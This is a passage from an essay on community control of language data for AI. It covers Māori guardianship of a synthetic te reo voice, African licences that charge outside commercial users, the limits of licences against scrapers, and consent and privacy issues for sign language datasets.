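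A synthetic voice built at the University of Waikato complicates guardianship. Kingsley Eng, a master's student supervised by Te Taka Keegan, built it to speak the dialect of the Waikato and Maniapoto iwi. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) says that an unrestricted gift from Google paid for the work, and that other iwi will be able to use the voice as a template for their own dialects. The voice was still in testing in February 2026. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* reports that a well-known local expert recorded about 2,200 sentences, and that even people close to her struggled to tell the synthetic voice from hers.

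The speaker has a strong claim to be the voice's guardian, because the software can make her appear to say things she never said. The iwi (tribes) also have a claim, because the dialect is shared and children may grow up learning it from this voice. The speaker could have a veto over what the voice is used to say, while the iwi decide which schools and companies may use it. The iwi would also have to decide who acts for them. Waikato alone is a confederation of 33 iwi and hapū (sub-tribes), according to a brief from the research programme Tikanga in Technology.

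Companies can take advantage of this by choosing the most agreeable partner. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Google worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the state's Māori Language Commission, to improve the pronunciation of place names in its maps in 2026. The commission has language experts and a public mandate, so it is a reasonable partner for correcting place names, but it would be a less obvious choice for permitting the use of recordings of one iwi's elders.

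### African licences that charge outsiders

Two African projects try to share data widely without giving it away to rich companies. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, came out of work by legal scholars at the University of Pretoria and their partners. It gives users in Africa and other developing countries broad rights for free, while users elsewhere must give something back to the community. The Esethu framework, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its collaborators, has its own licence and a dataset of isiXhosa speech recordings. It uses fees from commercial users outside Africa to pay for more data.

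Terms of use under NOODL and Esethu depend mainly on where a user is based, whereas those under the kaitiakitanga licence depend on what the user intends to do and whether Māori will benefit. A Nairobi start-up can find out quickly whether it qualifies for free use under an African licence, without waiting for a guardian to decide. But location is only a rough guide to intention. A charity in London may want the recordings for a free reading app, while a company in Lagos may want them for unwelcome phone calls. A large American company might also seek free access through an African subsidiary, so the definitions in such a licence matter a lot.

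The African approach probably suits a language with millions of speakers and many local developers better than one with a single trusted broadcaster. It would also be a poor fit for recordings containing sacred knowledge, because charging a fee for commercial use doesn't make a forbidden use acceptable.

### Licences and web scrapers

A licence binds people who sign it. It also helps against people who copy material without permission if copyright covers the material and the law does not exempt their use of it. Whether training AI on scraped recordings is exempt remains disputed. Copyright usually belongs to the broadcaster or the person who made the recording, and seldom to a people as a whole. The United Nations has declared that Indigenous peoples have the right to control their traditional knowledge, but the declaration provides no direct means of enforcing this right (University of Waikato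 intellectual property guidelines, 2024).

Te Hiku's better protection is keeping the data where companies cannot scrape it. It can also cut off users of its interface who break the agreement. It has less control over recordings that it broadcasts or that others upload. Once a company has trained a model on them, withdrawing permission achieves little unless the company agrees to retrain the model.

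Contracts can still be effective when both sides want to cooperate. A 2024 media release from RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, lists conditions for recordings supplied for Māori language tools. Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings beyond what was agreed, and a review must check whether the tools have become better at handling dialects and names no longer in use, which lets the suppliers find out whether their recordings helped.

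Communities need a law to deal with companies that never ask permission to use their data. The most useful first step would be to require companies to disclose where their training data came from, as Mahelona requested. Disclosure wouldn't establish who owns a recording, but it would at least let a community find out whether it had grounds for complaint.

### The cost of restricting access

Restricting data could leave speakers with worse tools. Small teams have less money than OpenAI, and a model trained on everybody's recordings might outperform several trained separately. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that having a tool on a website "is not the same as making it available in everybody's hand on their phone". Te Hiku accepts that it will eventually have to work with phone companies to do that.

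The Māori case suggests that communities can control their language data without giving up much in speech recognition. Te Hiku's model has about 120 million parameters, less than a tenth of Whisper's 1,550 million, and its error rate has fallen to 10 per cent on the speech the station cares about. Te Hiku also shares its work selectively. A researcher in the Cook Islands used its te reo data as a base for a related language and reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy with tens of hours of recordings.

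Few communities could repeat this. Te reo has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, an alphabet close to that of English and a large radio archive, and the government has funded Te Hiku's platform for seven years. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has around a dozen speakers and can express a whole sentence in a single word. Its speakers may depend much more on outside engineers, and conditions that deter those engineers could leave them without any language tools. Chatbots are also harder to build than speech recognisers because they need far more text than a small population has written.

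Openness has not always produced good tools. In 2017 the public freely contributed more than 67,000 place names to a campaign run with Google and Vodafone, so that an app could teach people to pronounce them. Google then told its partners that its voice platform could not recognise te reo Māori, as Waatea News (2022) reports, and the public did not get the app.

A speaker who wants dictation on her phone today loses something because of Te Hiku's caution, but she can use a commercial te reo product in the meantime. The case for restriction would be weaker if Te Hiku held the only usable recordings of a language and refused every partner.

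### What would carry over to signing data

Signers have more to lose than speakers when their data leak. Removing a name from a voice recording gives a speaker at least some protection, but an ordinary video of signing shows the signer's face. In *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* (2021), Bragg and colleagues explain that blurring the face removes part of the grammar.

To protect a signer's identity, developers can replace the video with tracked points on the body or put another face on the signer. Both methods may lose detail, and friends may still recognise the signer by how they move or what they talk about. Taiuru warns that outsiders can more easily identify people from small populations, such as Māori, in anonymised data, and Deaf communities are often smaller still. A video about a dispute at the only deaf school in a region may also identify people who never appear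 in it.

Consent forms for signing data should let signers agree separately to uses that carry different risks. A signer may be happy for researchers to measure handshapes but refuse to appear in a public dataset or have their face used for an avatar. They also need to be told, preferably in their own sign language, that they can have a video deleted but may not be able to remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

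Collective control is harder to arrange for sign language data. Māori guardianship rests on descent and on relationships between iwi, whereas most deaf children have hearing parents and join a signing community later. National deaf associations are the nearest equivalent, but they have the same limits on representation here as in their advisory work. Deaf communities also don't control many of the recordings. Broadcasters own the interpreted programmes, and signers upload videos to YouTube because video is how they publish in their own language. Asking them to keep their signing offline to avoid scrapers would mean asking them to stop publishing in that language.

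A deaf association would have the most leverage with new recordings of Deaf people conversing, because developers lack these and cannot get them by scraping interpreted television. The association could act as guardian of such a collection, allow research and dictation, and charge companies for commercial use. It could also prohibit any use that lets a hospital refuse a patient an interpreter, and end the access of any company that broke this rule. A company that already has 100,000 hours of signing might decline the offer, but it would then lack the kind of signing that Deaf scholars say its models most need.
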